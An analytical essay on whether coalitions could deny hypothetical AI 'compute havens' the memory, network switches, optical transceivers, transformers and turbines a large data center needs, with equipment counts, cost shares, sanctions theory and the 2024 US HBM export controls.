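# Memory, networking and power equipment as pressure points on AI data centers

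## What an AI data center needs, and what a compute haven is

An AI data center is a building or group of buildings that houses large numbers of specialized processors for training and running AI models. Training means adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, over many passes through text, images or other data. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Public argument about controlling AI hardware has mostly concerned the processors, which few companies can make. But the processors cannot do this work without memory, a network to join them and a large, steady supply of electricity. Some of the equipment that provides these also comes from few makers or takes a long time to arrive. Governments that wanted to stop AI work in a country outside their authority could try to withhold this equipment as well as the processors.

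### From the storage drive to the cluster

Training data is stored on drives in ordinary storage servers and travels over the building's network to the machines that hold the accelerators. An accelerator is the processor package that does most AI computation. It combines a logic chip, which performs the arithmetic, with memory, which holds the parameters and the data in use. Researchers often measure computing capacity in units of one accelerator, the H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022.

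Ordinary computer memory delivers data too slowly for this work. Accelerators instead use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked vertically, with connections running down through the stack. The stack sits beside the logic chip so that the wires between them can be short and very numerous. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and can read all of it about forty times a second. This speed matters because a model that writes text has to read its parameters (in the simplest arrangement, all of them) for every word or part of a word it produces. If the parameters filled the H100's memory, a single user would get about forty word parts a second, however fast the logic chip was.

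The largest models do not fit in one accelerator's memory, so builders connect the accelerators in a rack, a cabinet about as tall as a door, through a scale-up network. Its links are so fast that the group works much like one big processor. In Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack, 72 accelerators exchange data over copper cables and through switch chips, which route the data between them. Copper is cheap, but at these speeds the signal fades within a few meters.

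To join many racks into one cluster, builders add a scale-out network of switches and cables. Data leaves a server, passes through a nearby switch, often goes up through one or two more layers of switches, and comes back down to a server in another rack. Most of the longer runs use optical fiber. An optical transceiver, a plug-in module about the size of a finger, turns the electrical signal into light at one end of the fiber, and a matching module turns it back at the other, so each fiber link normally needs two transceivers.

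Training puts a much heavier load on this network than inference does. The accelerators split the work of each training step and must combine their results before starting the next, so slow links leave expensive processors idle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but only a very slow link to the outside. The group could still answer text requests, but it could not usefully join a large training run. An operator short of network equipment might therefore keep running its existing models but struggle to train new ones, unless training methods that need less communication could make up the difference.

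### From the grid to the chip

Electricity usually reaches a large data center at high voltage, often more than 100,000 volts, because this reduces the energy lost as heat in the wires. Ten times the voltage carries the same power with a tenth of the current, which cuts the heat loss to a hundredth because the loss varies with the square of the current. A chip runs at about one volt, so the voltage is lowered in stages. At a substation near the site, a grid transformer, an iron core wound with separate coils of wire, lowers it to some tens of thousands of volts. Smaller transformers beside the building lower it to a few hundred. Power supplies in or near the racks then convert alternating current to direct current, and circuits next to each accelerator make the last reduction.

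A developer can generate electricity on site if the grid cannot deliver enough power soon enough. At large scale, developers usually use gas turbines, in which burning gas spins a shaft that drives a generator. A turbine can replace the grid connection but generally not the transformers, because the generator's output is still at the wrong voltage for the racks. Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, so the site also needs pumps, chillers and other cooling equipment.

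### The compute haven

A compute haven is a jurisdiction outside an international AI agreement that hosts AI training or deployment the agreement forbids. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) introduced the term by comparison with a tax haven. It describes a state that sets itself up as an unregulated home for AI development and so undercuts the security, rules and competitiveness of states that regulate. Compute havens are hypothetical, because no international agreement limiting AI training is in force, and no coalition has cut off a country's data center equipment for being one. The nearest evidence comes from US export controls on China, sanctions on other states, and data on who makes the equipment.

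How big a haven would be depends on what the agreement forbids. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps used to measure computation, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Some published models already exceed that limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the paper's estimate. By the paper's figures, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the limit. At that rate a thousand H100s would need about twelve days, and they would fit in one modest building.

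Belfield describes a much larger project, a possible training run in 2030 that would take tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power, about the demand of a city of a million people. A country that could power the thousand-chip building from its existing grid might be unable to build the 5-gigawatt site without imported transformers or turbines. The draft treaty's thresholds are, according to its drafters, best guesses that negotiators would have to revise. Changing them would also change which equipment a haven needs.

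### The vocabulary of export control

Export control is the usual legal tool for refusing goods to a foreign buyer. A government publishes a control list of products with technical descriptions. Whether a company needs a license to ship a listed product, and whether officials grant one, depends on the product, the destination (the country where it will end up), the end user (the person or organization that will use it) and the end use. For some combinations officials apply a presumption of denial, which means that they refuse the license unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to grant it. The US rules for commercial and dual-use goods are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Each product on the US list has a code called an ECCN, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Goods that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labeled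 EAR99, and a seller can usually export them without a license. Diversion is the resale or rerouting of goods to a buyer who is barred from receiving them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the chip controls rely on someone being able to check the end user after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but they don't provide a way to do either.

### What the proposed agreements would withhold

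Belfield's plan is the narrowest. His Secure Chips Agreement is modeled on the 1970 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only states whose AI regulation met an international agency's standards could import state-of-the-art AI chips. The agreement would need active participation from only a few places, since Belfield locates the key suppliers in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The controls would cover only the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, not switches, transceivers, transformers or turbines. Networking comes up only because members might sell bandwidth-limited chips to states they did not trust with the full versions.

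He draws the line there because he and his co-authors estimated that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips (those made on processes finer than 7 nanometers), so controlling them would barely affect ordinary trade. Controlling transformers would affect it more, because the same equipment supplies hospitals and homes.

Scher and colleagues go further. In their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would apply a presumption of denial to any sale of AI chips, or of equipment for making them, to a non-member. International monitors would follow production from the fabrication of HBM and logic chips onward. The draft defines "AI hardware" broadly, to include networking equipment, power supplies and cooling, but does not use the term in its rules on sales to non-members. It uses the term in the articles on powering down equipment that inspectors cannot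 verify, making a violator give equipment up and, as a last resort, destroying it.

Another clause in the same draft may cover more than its drafters discuss. It would bar members from selling non-AI "advanced computer chips" to non-members without authorization, and the definition includes any chip made on a 28-nanometer process or better. Read literally, that would include the chips inside modern HBM and high-end network switches, and the signal-processing chips in many fast optical transceivers. The text doesn't specify whether the rule still applies once a chip is built into a finished switch. The clause would not cover transformers or turbines, so to restrict those, a coalition would have to use the article that places trade restrictions and economic sanctions ahead of sabotage or military action.

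The wider literature has the same gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals, including the Scher draft, into categories. Three proposals include export controls on AI chips, two include controls on chipmaking equipment, and one includes controls on non-AI chips. No category covers withholding memory, network or power equipment, although the grouping could have hidden a minor provision. Five proposals would, however, monitor power consumption to find hidden data centers, and five would restrict the bandwidth or latency of chips that inspectors already supervise.

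A national strategy can have the same focus without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states track where high-end AI chips are and stop smuggling to "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. It recommends monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and building location features into the chips.

### Why look past the logic chip

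A country might already hold many accelerators before anyone tried to deny it more. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by Epoch AI, a research institute, of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them, and attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to other owners, including smaller known companies and unknown ones. A member could also become a haven by leaving the agreement. The Scher draft would require a departing state to give twelve months' notice and to surrender or disable its large chip clusters, but its drafters acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons program despite sanctions.

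Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations make old ones uncompetitive within a few years or even months. That is a good argument about a race at the frontier, but it is weaker for a haven that only has to cross a fixed line, since 10²⁴ operations on old chips break the same rule as 10²⁴ on new ones. Withholding other equipment does not fully solve the problem either, because a country whose accelerators are already running has its switches and transformers in place, and transformers last for decades. Refusing to supply more would still hinder repairs, expansion, and any attempt to gather scattered chips into one large cluster.

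A haven could also buy chips from a non-member, and how much this matters depends on who has signed. Scher and colleagues note that China has an emerging domestic supply chain that produces some notable AI chips. In their plan, China is a founding member and would refuse the sale. If only the United States and its allies signed, a haven could order Chinese accelerators, and the allies would have to restrict the inputs to those accelerators, above all HBM, or the other equipment its data center needs.

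Chips can also be smuggled. Belfield reported that most assessments found little diversion of chips under the existing US controls, and he expected a treaty to create the same incentive to evade it. The simplest method Scher and Thiergart describe for locating chips, having inspectors visit and count them, requires that smuggling be prevented. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking chips from the factory would in principle work at any scale, but they concede that acquiring chips illegally, for example in transit, gets easier when a buyer needs fewer.

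Accelerators are small and valuable, which makes them well suited to smuggling. Other data center parts vary widely in how easy they are to smuggle. An optical transceiver fits in a coat pocket. A large grid transformer can weigh more than a hundred tons and travels on special trailers or rail cars, so it is hard to move unseen. But a buyer could still order one for a steel mill and connect it to a data center instead.

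## How much equipment a haven would have to import

The amount of equipment depends on the size of the site. This section uses the example of a data center with 100,000 current accelerators, which is close to the scale of the largest training runs that companies have described. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft and three chip companies, reports on a job that used 75,000 accelerators at once.

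It is also much bigger than a haven would need to break the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, each doing 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, would reach the limit in about 42 minutes at peak speed. Actual training is slower than that, but would still reach the limit within hours.

### The racks and the memory inside them

The example uses the Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to the GB200 rack. Nvidia says it is in full production and has 72 Rubin accelerators and 36 ordinary processors (CPUs) per rack. A site with 100,000 accelerators therefore needs 1,389 racks.

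Each accelerator carries 288 gigabytes of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM. Assuming this comes as eight stacks of 36 gigabytes, the site needs 8 × 100,000 = 800,000 stacks. If each stack is twelve memory chips high, that is 9.6 million memory chips. The stacks arrive inside the accelerators, so the haven would order HBM separately only if it made its own accelerators. It would then also need a source of logic chips and a factory to join them to the memory. Choosing the previous generation would not reduce the number much, since each accelerator in Nvidia's GB300 rack also carries 288 gigabytes, in the older HBM3E.

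A complete rack includes networking and power equipment as well as accelerators. GIGABYTE's *DLB2 CB3 datasheet*, for a GB300 rack, lists 18 trays of accelerators and CPUs, nine trays of scale-up switches, the network adapters that connect the rack to the rest of the cluster, and six power shelves. A coalition that refused to sell complete racks would also withhold all of this equipment. Restricting the scale-up switch chips separately would matter only to a haven that designed its own racks.

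### Counting switches

The racks do not include the scale-out network. Its size depends mainly on the number of ports per switch, which engineers call k.

In a two-tier network of k-port switches, each lower switch uses half its ports for accelerators and half for links to upper switches. Each upper switch has one link to every lower switch, so there can be k lower switches, which together serve k × k/2 = k²/2 endpoints (network ports on accelerators). Each lower switch's k/2 upward links go to different upper switches, so there are k/2 upper switches and 3k/2 switches in total. Engineers call this design non-blocking because the lower switches have as much capacity going up as coming down, so all the endpoints can in principle send at full speed at once.

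Two tiers of 64-port switches join only 64²/2 = 2,048 accelerators. To join more, a builder can add a third tier. With k-port switches, the builder makes k groups, called pods, each with k/2 lower switches, k/2 middle switches and k²/4 endpoints, then links the pods through (k/2)² top switches. This joins k³/4 endpoints with k² + k²/4 = 5k²/4 switches. With 64-port switches, the network has 5,120 switches and joins 65,536 endpoints, still too few for the example site.

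Araujo and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting each accelerator's 800-gigabit connection into eight and attaching each part to a separate network, called a plane. A switch that handles 51.2 terabits (trillion bits) per second can then have 512 ports of 100 gigabits instead of 64 ports of 800 gigabits. With k = 512 ports per switch, one plane joins 512²/2 = 131,072 endpoints using 512 lower and 256 upper switches, or 768 in total. Per accelerator, the eight planes together need three-fifths as many switches and two-thirds as many transceivers as a three-tier network with the same bandwidth.

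Rubin accelerators need twice as much bandwidth. Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet gives 28.8 terabytes per second of scale-out bandwidth per rack. If that counts both directions, as Nvidia's current specifications do, each accelerator can send 1.6 terabits per second. The example therefore uses a newer switch, which *Multi-Plane HyperX* (Wang, Lei and Dong, 2026) assumes handles 102.4 terabits per second as 512 ports of 200 gigabits. With one port per accelerator in each plane, eight planes supply the full 1.6 terabits. For 100,000 accelerators, each plane needs 391 lower switches (100,000 ÷ 256, rounded up) and the full 256 upper ones, which makes 647 per plane and 5,176 in total.

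Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* describes a design for 9,216 Rubin accelerators with 128 lower and 64 upper switches, which matches the two-tier formula for switches with 144 ports. Storage and management traffic uses separate networks, for which Nvidia's *Network Fabrics* lists 76 more switches at the same scale. At that ratio, the example site would need about 800 more switches, bringing its total to roughly 6,000.

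The older 51.2-terabit switches have 256 ports at 200 gigabits each, so two tiers of them connect only 32,768 accelerators. A haven that could get nothing newer could build a three-tier network, which would take about 15,600 switches, not counting storage and management. It could instead halve the bandwidth per accelerator, which would let it keep two tiers and use about as many switches as in the main example. Or it could put fewer links in the upper tier. *RailX* (2025) describes a network of 64-port switches with three times as much capacity downward as upward, which connects 3,072 chips instead of 2,048 but has only a third of the bandwidth across the cluster. The lower bandwidth would slow training that needs constant communication between distant racks.

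The multi-plane design also needs network adapters that can spread traffic evenly over all the planes and put packets back in order. These adapters come with the racks. Araujo and colleagues have published their protocol under an open license, so a coalition could not withhold the protocol itself.

### Counting transceivers

A non-blocking two-tier network has two links for every endpoint, one from the accelerator to a lower switch and one from a lower switch to an upper one. At two transceivers per optical link, that makes four transceivers per endpoint. A three-tier network has three links per endpoint and needs six transceivers.

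The example site has eight endpoints per accelerator, one in each plane, so it needs 100,000 × 8 × 4 = 3.2 million transceivers of 200 gigabits. Operators usually buy modules that carry several links. In the clusters that Araujo and colleagues describe, one 800-gigabit module can carry four 200-gigabit links, so the site would need 800,000 of these modules.

Copper cables can replace the optical links in the first tier, which halves the number of optical links and cuts the total to 400,000 modules. But the lower switches must then sit within a few meters of the accelerators they serve. The layout would be tight, because a group of 256 accelerators fills about three and a half racks and needs eight lower switches, one for each plane. Araujo and colleagues describe optical modules at the accelerator end of their links, even though their networks have only two tiers. A haven that expected trouble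 buying transceivers would have more reason to try copper.

### Electrical load

Nvidia gives the maximum design power of a Vera Rubin rack as 227 kilowatts, so 1,389 racks would draw up to 315 megawatts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* puts the limit for one accelerator at 2,300 watts, after a reported increase of 500 watts. At that limit, the accelerators take 230 megawatts. The other 85 megawatts is server overhead, which covers CPUs, ordinary memory, scale-up switches, adapters and power supply losses.

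The scale-out switches add about 29 megawatts for the site. *Opus* (2026), a paper on optical networks for AI data centers, counts 48.6 watts for each 800-gigabit switch port. A two-tier network has three switch ports per endpoint, which at 1.6 terabits is equivalent to six 800-gigabit ports per accelerator. Allowing another 6 megawatts for storage, management and other equipment brings the computing load to 350 megawatts.

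Cooling and electrical losses add to the equipment's power draw. In a 100-megawatt site that Nvidia presents as representative, this overhead takes 20 megawatts and leaves 80 for equipment. At that ratio, the site here would need about 440 megawatts. *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, from the rack builder Supermicro, plans 5 megawatts for every 1,152 accelerators, or 434 megawatts for 100,000. Supermicro does not break down its 5 megawatts, so the close match between the two totals may be partly luck. With very efficient cooling that adds only 10% to the equipment load, the site would need 385 megawatts.

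Nvidia also advertises a much lower figure, based on an illustrative scenario in which 400 Rubin accelerators run on one megawatt. At that rate, the example site would need 250 megawatts. The saving comes from software that moves unused power between racks. The scenario covers inference, and Nvidia acknowledges that training leaves less power to move. Its testing is still in progress. Nvidia also advises operators to size the wiring and cooling near the racks for the full 227 kilowatts, so the software would reduce the haven's need for grid transformers and turbines more than its need for local equipment.

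Older accelerators would use less power but do less work. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, puts the GB300's all-in power at 2.12 kilowatts per accelerator, or 212 megawatts for 100,000.

### Transformers and turbines

Makers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA). A load is slightly higher in MVA than in megawatts because some of the current does no useful work. If 95% of the MVA is useful power, a 440-megawatt load requires 463 MVA, which five 100 MVA grid transformers would carry. A careful operator would run a sixth, so that one could fail without stopping the site, and store a seventh in case a replacement took years to arrive. A haven could choose fewer, larger units, but each spare would then be larger too.

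The haven would need 155 of the smaller 3 MVA transformers beside the building to carry the load, or about 200 to have a reasonable number of spares.

If the haven generated its own power, it would need spare turbines because it would have no grid to fall back on. Makers rate gas turbines at 15 °C, and output drops in hotter weather because warm air is thinner. Assuming a 10% loss, a 50-megawatt turbine produces 45 megawatts, so ten carry the load. Two more, one for maintenance and one for breakdowns, bring the total to twelve turbines and 600 megawatts. With 250-megawatt turbines, the same loss and two spares give a total of four turbines and 1,000 megawatts, because each spare is larger. Araujo and colleagues say they start large training jobs slowly to avoid destabilizing the power grid. An isolated plant would be less able to absorb sudden changes in load, so it might also need batteries.

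A small haven would avoid most of this. Supermicro's 5-megawatt unit of 1,152 accelerators fits in 16 racks and would not need a 100-MVA transformer. Nvidia's SuperPOD design for the same number of accelerators has 24 switches in its main network. At peak 16-bit speed, the Supermicro unit would perform 10²⁴ operations in two and a half days.

### The bill of equipment

Nvidia does not publish a price for the rack, so the cost shares below assume round figures of $6 million per rack, $600 per HBM stack, and $10 million per megawatt of computing load for the building, cooling and electrical equipment. They also assume $4 million per large transformer, $150,000 per small one and $1 million per megawatt of installed turbines. Wang and colleagues assume $40,000 for a switch without software and $450 for an 800-gigabit transceiver, while *Opus* gives $879 for the transceiver.

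On these figures, a site on grid power costs about $12.5 billion. If the racks cost half as much, the transceivers' share would rise to between 4% and 8%, and the transformers' share would still be below 1%. Paying ten times the normal price for every transformer would add only about 4% to the total. High prices would therefore do little to stop a determined buyer, as long as someone was willing to sell.

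| Item | Quantity | Rough share of cost | How the haven gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, in complete racks | 100,000 in 1,389 racks | 66% | Buys the racks |
| HBM | 800,000 stacks | 4%, within the rack price | Already inside the accelerators |
| CPUs, scale-up switches, network adapters, rack power supplies | 1,389 sets | Within the rack price | Already inside the racks |
| Scale-out, storage and management switches | About 6,000 | 2% | Buys separately |
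| 800-gigabit optical transceivers | 800,000, or 400,000 with copper in the first tier | 3–6%, or 1–3% with copper | Buys separately |
| Building, cooling and electrical equipment | For a 440-megawatt site | 28% | Buys separately, some of it locally |
| Grid transformers, 100 MVA | 7, including 2 spares | Under 1%, within the line above | Buys separately |
| Smaller transformers, 3 MVA | About 200 | Under 1%, within the same line | Buys separately |
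| Gas turbines, if the site makes its own power | 12 of 50 megawatts | About 5% extra | Buys separately |

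## How to tell a usable lever from a mere shortage

Long waiting times for equipment a haven needs don't by themselves give a coalition leverage over it, because a backlog delays every buyer. Suppose a factory builds 100 large transformers a year and already has orders for 300. Anyone who orders today, including a haven, waits three years. A rich haven can shorten its wait by paying more or by buying another customer's place in the queue. Transformers are such a small part of a site's cost that even a very high price would not deter the haven, and the buyer who then waited longer would probably be a small electric utility.

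A coalition gains leverage only if suppliers can and do refuse one buyer while still serving the rest. A shortage makes refusal cheaper, because a factory with a full order book can turn the haven away and sell the unit to the next customer without losing revenue. In a slack market, refusal costs the factory a sale, so the coalition may have to compel or compensate it.

### The theory of chokepoints

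The usual starting point is *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019), which explains when a state can use economic ties to coerce others. It describes the world economy as a set of networks in which a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. Hubs grow out of ordinary business decisions. Each bank that joins a payment messaging system makes it more useful to other banks, so newcomers choose the system that most banks already use. SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks, grew from about 500 member firms in 1977 to some 11,000 in 2016. A state with authority over such a hub can watch the traffic (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from the hub (the "chokepoint effect").

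The state also needs laws and agencies that can make the hub's operator obey, and if the hubs sit in several states, those states may have to act together. In 2012 the European Union, under US pressure, barred SWIFT from serving sanctioned Iranian banks, and Iran's foreign minister later made lifting the ban a priority in the nuclear talks. When the United States left the resulting deal in 2018, the EU opposed a new cutoff, but SWIFT dropped key Iranian institutions under the threat of US sanctions. The United States had authority over most of the internet's hubs but few legal tools for making its internet companies cut off other countries.

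Data center equipment only partly fits Farrell and Newman's theory. A transformer works just as well if nobody else buys from the same maker, so buyers stay with a supplier mainly because another factory would take time and money to build. Farrell and Newman exclude commodities that have many suppliers and need no network, and they exclude oil because its market has no single point of control.

Drezner (2020) argues in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* that control of a hub makes a state more likely to attempt coercion but does not guarantee success. US financial sanctions on Iran and Venezuela had won no concessions when he wrote, although the threat of penalties did work on US allies in Europe. Older research found that sanctions work best when the demand is clear, several states cooperate, no outside power supports the target, and neither side expects much further conflict.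 Drezner thinks that hubs make cooperation less necessary and outside support for the target less likely. For goods without a hub, such as transformers, both conditions would still matter.

His argument is less damaging if the coalition doesn't need the haven's government to give in. *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026) separates measures that coerce a government from measures that weaken it by denying it technology, capital or markets, and puts US chip controls on China in the second group. A coalition could count a measure as successful if the haven lacked the equipment to do the forbidden work, even if its government never changed its mind.

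Gholz and Hughes (2021), in *Market structure and economic sanctions*, dispute how much harm a refusal to supply does. They found that Japanese industry adjusted and avoided most of the damage from China's reported embargo on rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, during a dispute between the two countries in September 2010. The case had looked ideal for the sanctioning side because China's share of world output had reached 97%, according to the Strauss Center's *In CFR Report, Gholz Examines Case of China, Rare Earth Elements* (2014).

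The evidence from this case is disputed. China denied imposing an embargo, and Japanese customs data showed no obvious pattern. Shipments resumed after Japan released the Chinese fishing boat captain whose arrest had started the dispute, so Drezner treats the embargo as an apparent success, but one that weakened China's leverage in the long run.

### Suppliers and substitutes

The coalition should first count the suppliers and the states they are in. If three suppliers are all in one state, that state's government can act alone, but if they are in three states, the three governments have to agree. Fishman says the state or group of allies controlling a chokepoint typically holds close to 90% of the market. The dollar is used in nearly that share of foreign exchange transactions, and China refines about that share of the world's rare earths.

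His figure suits a target the size of China, but a small haven could meet its needs from the remaining 10%. Suppose, for illustration, that the world buys 300,000 large switches a year and that coalition members make 90% of them. The other 30,000 would be five times the roughly 6,000 that the 100,000-accelerator site needs. The haven would outbid the usual customers for the switches it needed, and those customers would then buy from the coalition. Oil sellers and buyers rearranged their trade in much the same way after the Arab embargo of 1973. Market share therefore matters less than whether any supplier outside the coalition can fill an order of the haven's size. That supplier may itself depend on parts or tools from coalition members, which would let the coalition put pressure on it indirectly.

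The time needed to replace a lost supply varies widely. In January 2020 the United States bought about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, and shelves emptied when China kept its masks at home. American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year, so Fishman concludes that masks were never a true chokepoint. A typical rare earth mine, by contrast, takes nine years to start production.

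A haven may also be able to find a substitute without a new source of supply. During the rare earth embargo, magnet makers changed their alloys to use less of the metals and refineries temporarily switched to other catalysts, according to *China's Rare Earths Aren't as Rare as You Think*, a Human Progress newsletter that argues against alarm about such dependence. A haven could also settle for older or less convenient equipment, such as a larger number of older switches. The relevant time is how long the haven needs to reach the fastest adequate option.

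A country may start building a substitute before a supplier cuts it off. After the United States sanctioned Russia over Crimea in 2014, China started its own payment system, CIPS, in 2015. Fishman reports that it now has about 1,700 participating institutions. It is much smaller than SWIFT, but China could expand it if the United States ever cut China off from the dollar.

### Stocks and the life of the equipment

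A coalition should measure a haven's stock by how long it would last at the haven's rate of use. A warehouse of 1,000 modules is a ten-year supply for a site that replaces 100 a year, but a site under construction might need them all in a week.

Private owners may also hold on to a stock when supply is uncertain. Gholz and Hughes describe Santoku, a Japanese rare earth company that had stored a year's supply of grinding waste to recycle into magnets. During the crisis, its customers asked it to expand the store to two years' supply instead of drawing on it. A government could order the release of a stock, so a state-run haven might use its stocks more fully than private industry would.

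The importance of a stock depends on how quickly the item is used up or wears out. Fuel, filters and failed parts need continual replacement, but a transformer may run for decades, so a haven that has finished building hardly needs a stock of transformers.

### Diversion, harm to others and retaliation

A refusal to supply goods fails if they reach the haven through someone else. Coalition members can trace an item more easily if it is large, if few units change hands each year, and if the maker's engineers have to install it. Small goods with many ordinary buyers are harder to trace. Rare earths, for example, normally trade in such small volumes that Gholz and Hughes estimate part of one small ship's cargo could meet a substantial fraction of Japan's usual demand. According to Human Progress, Beijing could not police thousands of small miners, and metal left China through neighboring countries.

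The coalition must also work out who else would lose supply, since hospitals, homes and factories use some of the same equipment. Exempting hospitals protects patients, but the haven could then disguise its orders as hospital purchases, so someone has to check where each unit ends up.

The coalition's own economy can suffer too. Fishman's example is Canada, which sends more than 75% of its exports to the United States and seems highly exposed to US tariffs. But an economist he cites estimated that a 25% tariff would cost about $700 per American household. The administration exempted most Canadian goods, and by December 2025 the effective rate was 3.1%.

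The haven or its friends may have something to withhold in return. Fishman writes that China earned about $3.4 billion from exports of rare earths and magnets in 2024. He cites an estimate by researchers at the US Geological Survey that the United States would lose more than $600 billion if its supply of just one of these metals, neodymium, fell by 30%. That seems too high given how Japanese industry adapted after 2010, but even a tenth of it would be many times what China earned from the exports.

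*The Weaponized World Economy*, a later Foreign Affairs essay by Farrell and Newman, presents the June 2025 framework deal between Washington and Beijing as a turning point, after which the United States was learning what it is like to be the target of such measures. Smaller states can retaliate too. In 2026 Iran disrupted the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas, by hitting a few ships with cheap drones and missiles. A haven that exports energy or sits beside a shipping route might do something similar.

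### The denial period

Stock and substitutes can be combined into one figure, the denial period. This is the time to a substitute minus the time the stock lasts, both counted from the day of refusal, and never below zero:

denial period = max(0, time to a substitute − time the stock lasts)

If the stock lasts 12 months and an adequate substitute arrives after 18, the haven goes without the item for 6 months. Small changes in those times can erase the gap.

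| Situation | Stock lasts | Substitute arrives after | Denial period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 12 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| The haven has no stock | 0 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| An early warning lets the haven buy six more months' supply | 18 months | 18 months | 0 months |
| The haven cuts its use by a third | 18 months | 18 months | 0 months |
| The haven began work on the substitute six months before the refusal | 12 months | 12 months | 0 months |

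Fishman advises against tightening sanctions step by step, because targets start adapting at the first restriction. The table supports this advice, since any warning gives the haven time to add to its stock or start work on a substitute.

In the starting case, the haven also runs normally for a year before the gap begins. In that year, even a modest site already able to train could break the draft treaty's limit, so the refusal would have to cover something the haven still needed before it could start training.

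A backlog can reduce the effect of a refusal because the haven might have had to wait anyway. If coalition factories quote every customer 15 months, a haven with a 12-month stock would go without for 3 months even without a refusal. The refusal adds only the other 3 months of the 6-month gap. If the factories quote 18 months or more, the refusal adds nothing, unless the haven could have paid to jump the queue.

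Planners should also avoid putting average estimates into the formula, because this can understate the denial period. Suppose the stock lasts 18 months and the substitute is equally likely to take 12 months or 24. Using the average of 18 months gives a denial period of zero. But there is a 50% chance that the haven would go without for 6 months, so the expected denial period is 3 months.

When a coalition refuses to supply several items at once, the longest denial period sets the delay, because a site needs every input but the haven can look for all the substitutes at the same time. If the haven would go without switches for 6 months and transceivers for 4, starting on the same day, the site is delayed by 6 months. Refusing transceivers as well would still raise the haven's costs, and it would protect the coalition if it had overestimated how long the haven would go without switches.

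### New equipment and upkeep

A haven uses up its stock of long-lasting equipment only by building. If it has six uninstalled transformers and installs one every two months, the stock lasts a year. If it stops building, it needs no more until one fails. Refusing to supply new equipment therefore limits a haven's growth, and has the most effect on one that has not yet built its site.

Refusing to supply spare parts, software and service gradually degrades equipment that is already running. The speed depends on how often parts fail and how much capacity each failure removes. At an invented failure rate of 2% a year, the haven would need 16,000 replacements a year for the 800,000 transceivers at the 100,000-accelerator site. Without spares, about 90% of the transceivers would still work after five years, and the haven could move some from idle racks to busy ones. Each failure of a large unit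 removes more capacity. A site with seven 100 MVA transformers and a 463 MVA load could lose two without harm, but a third failure would leave it with 400 MVA, about 86% of what it needs. Such failures might be years apart.

Makers can sometimes withhold software and service without stopping a shipment, as they would have to do with parts. A switch without updates may keep forwarding data despite known faults and security holes, while equipment that needs a renewed license or the maker's diagnostic tools could stop working sooner. However, software is easy to copy, and a haven can hire experienced engineers. The coalition also loses information when service ends, because a maker that maintains a machine learns how its owner uses it.

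Cutting off maintenance may also alarm customers who have done nothing wrong, because it shows that their own equipment could lose support. Fishman reports that European governments are paying for their own cloud services because they fear Washington could use the dominance of American providers against them, although it has not yet done so. The effect on the target can be severe when its business depends on a steady supply of foreign parts. Drezner notes that US measures threatened to bankrupt the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE, an outcome the Trump administration had neither expected nor intended. According to Farrell and Newman, the episode led the Chinese government to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers.

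## High-bandwidth memory and the December 2024 US controls

In December 2024 the United States restricted exports of standalone HBM to China, Macau and about twenty other countries under US arms embargoes. This is the closest existing example of a government withholding a data center input other than the processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes the EAR, wanted to slow China's production of its own accelerators. A compute haven might not make accelerators, so the same rule could affect it very differently.

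### From memory wafer to finished accelerator

HBM is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, which stores each bit as a charge in a capacitor. A factory makes hundreds of memory chips, called dies, on one silicon wafer. For HBM, the factory also etches narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias carry signals and power between the dies once they are stacked. A typical hole might be 5 micrometers wide and 50 micrometers deep.

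BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which set out the new controls, describes the etching tools that high-volume production needs. These tools make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, remove more than 7 micrometers of silicon a minute and vary by less than 2%. At 7 micrometers a minute, a 50-micrometer hole takes about seven minutes.

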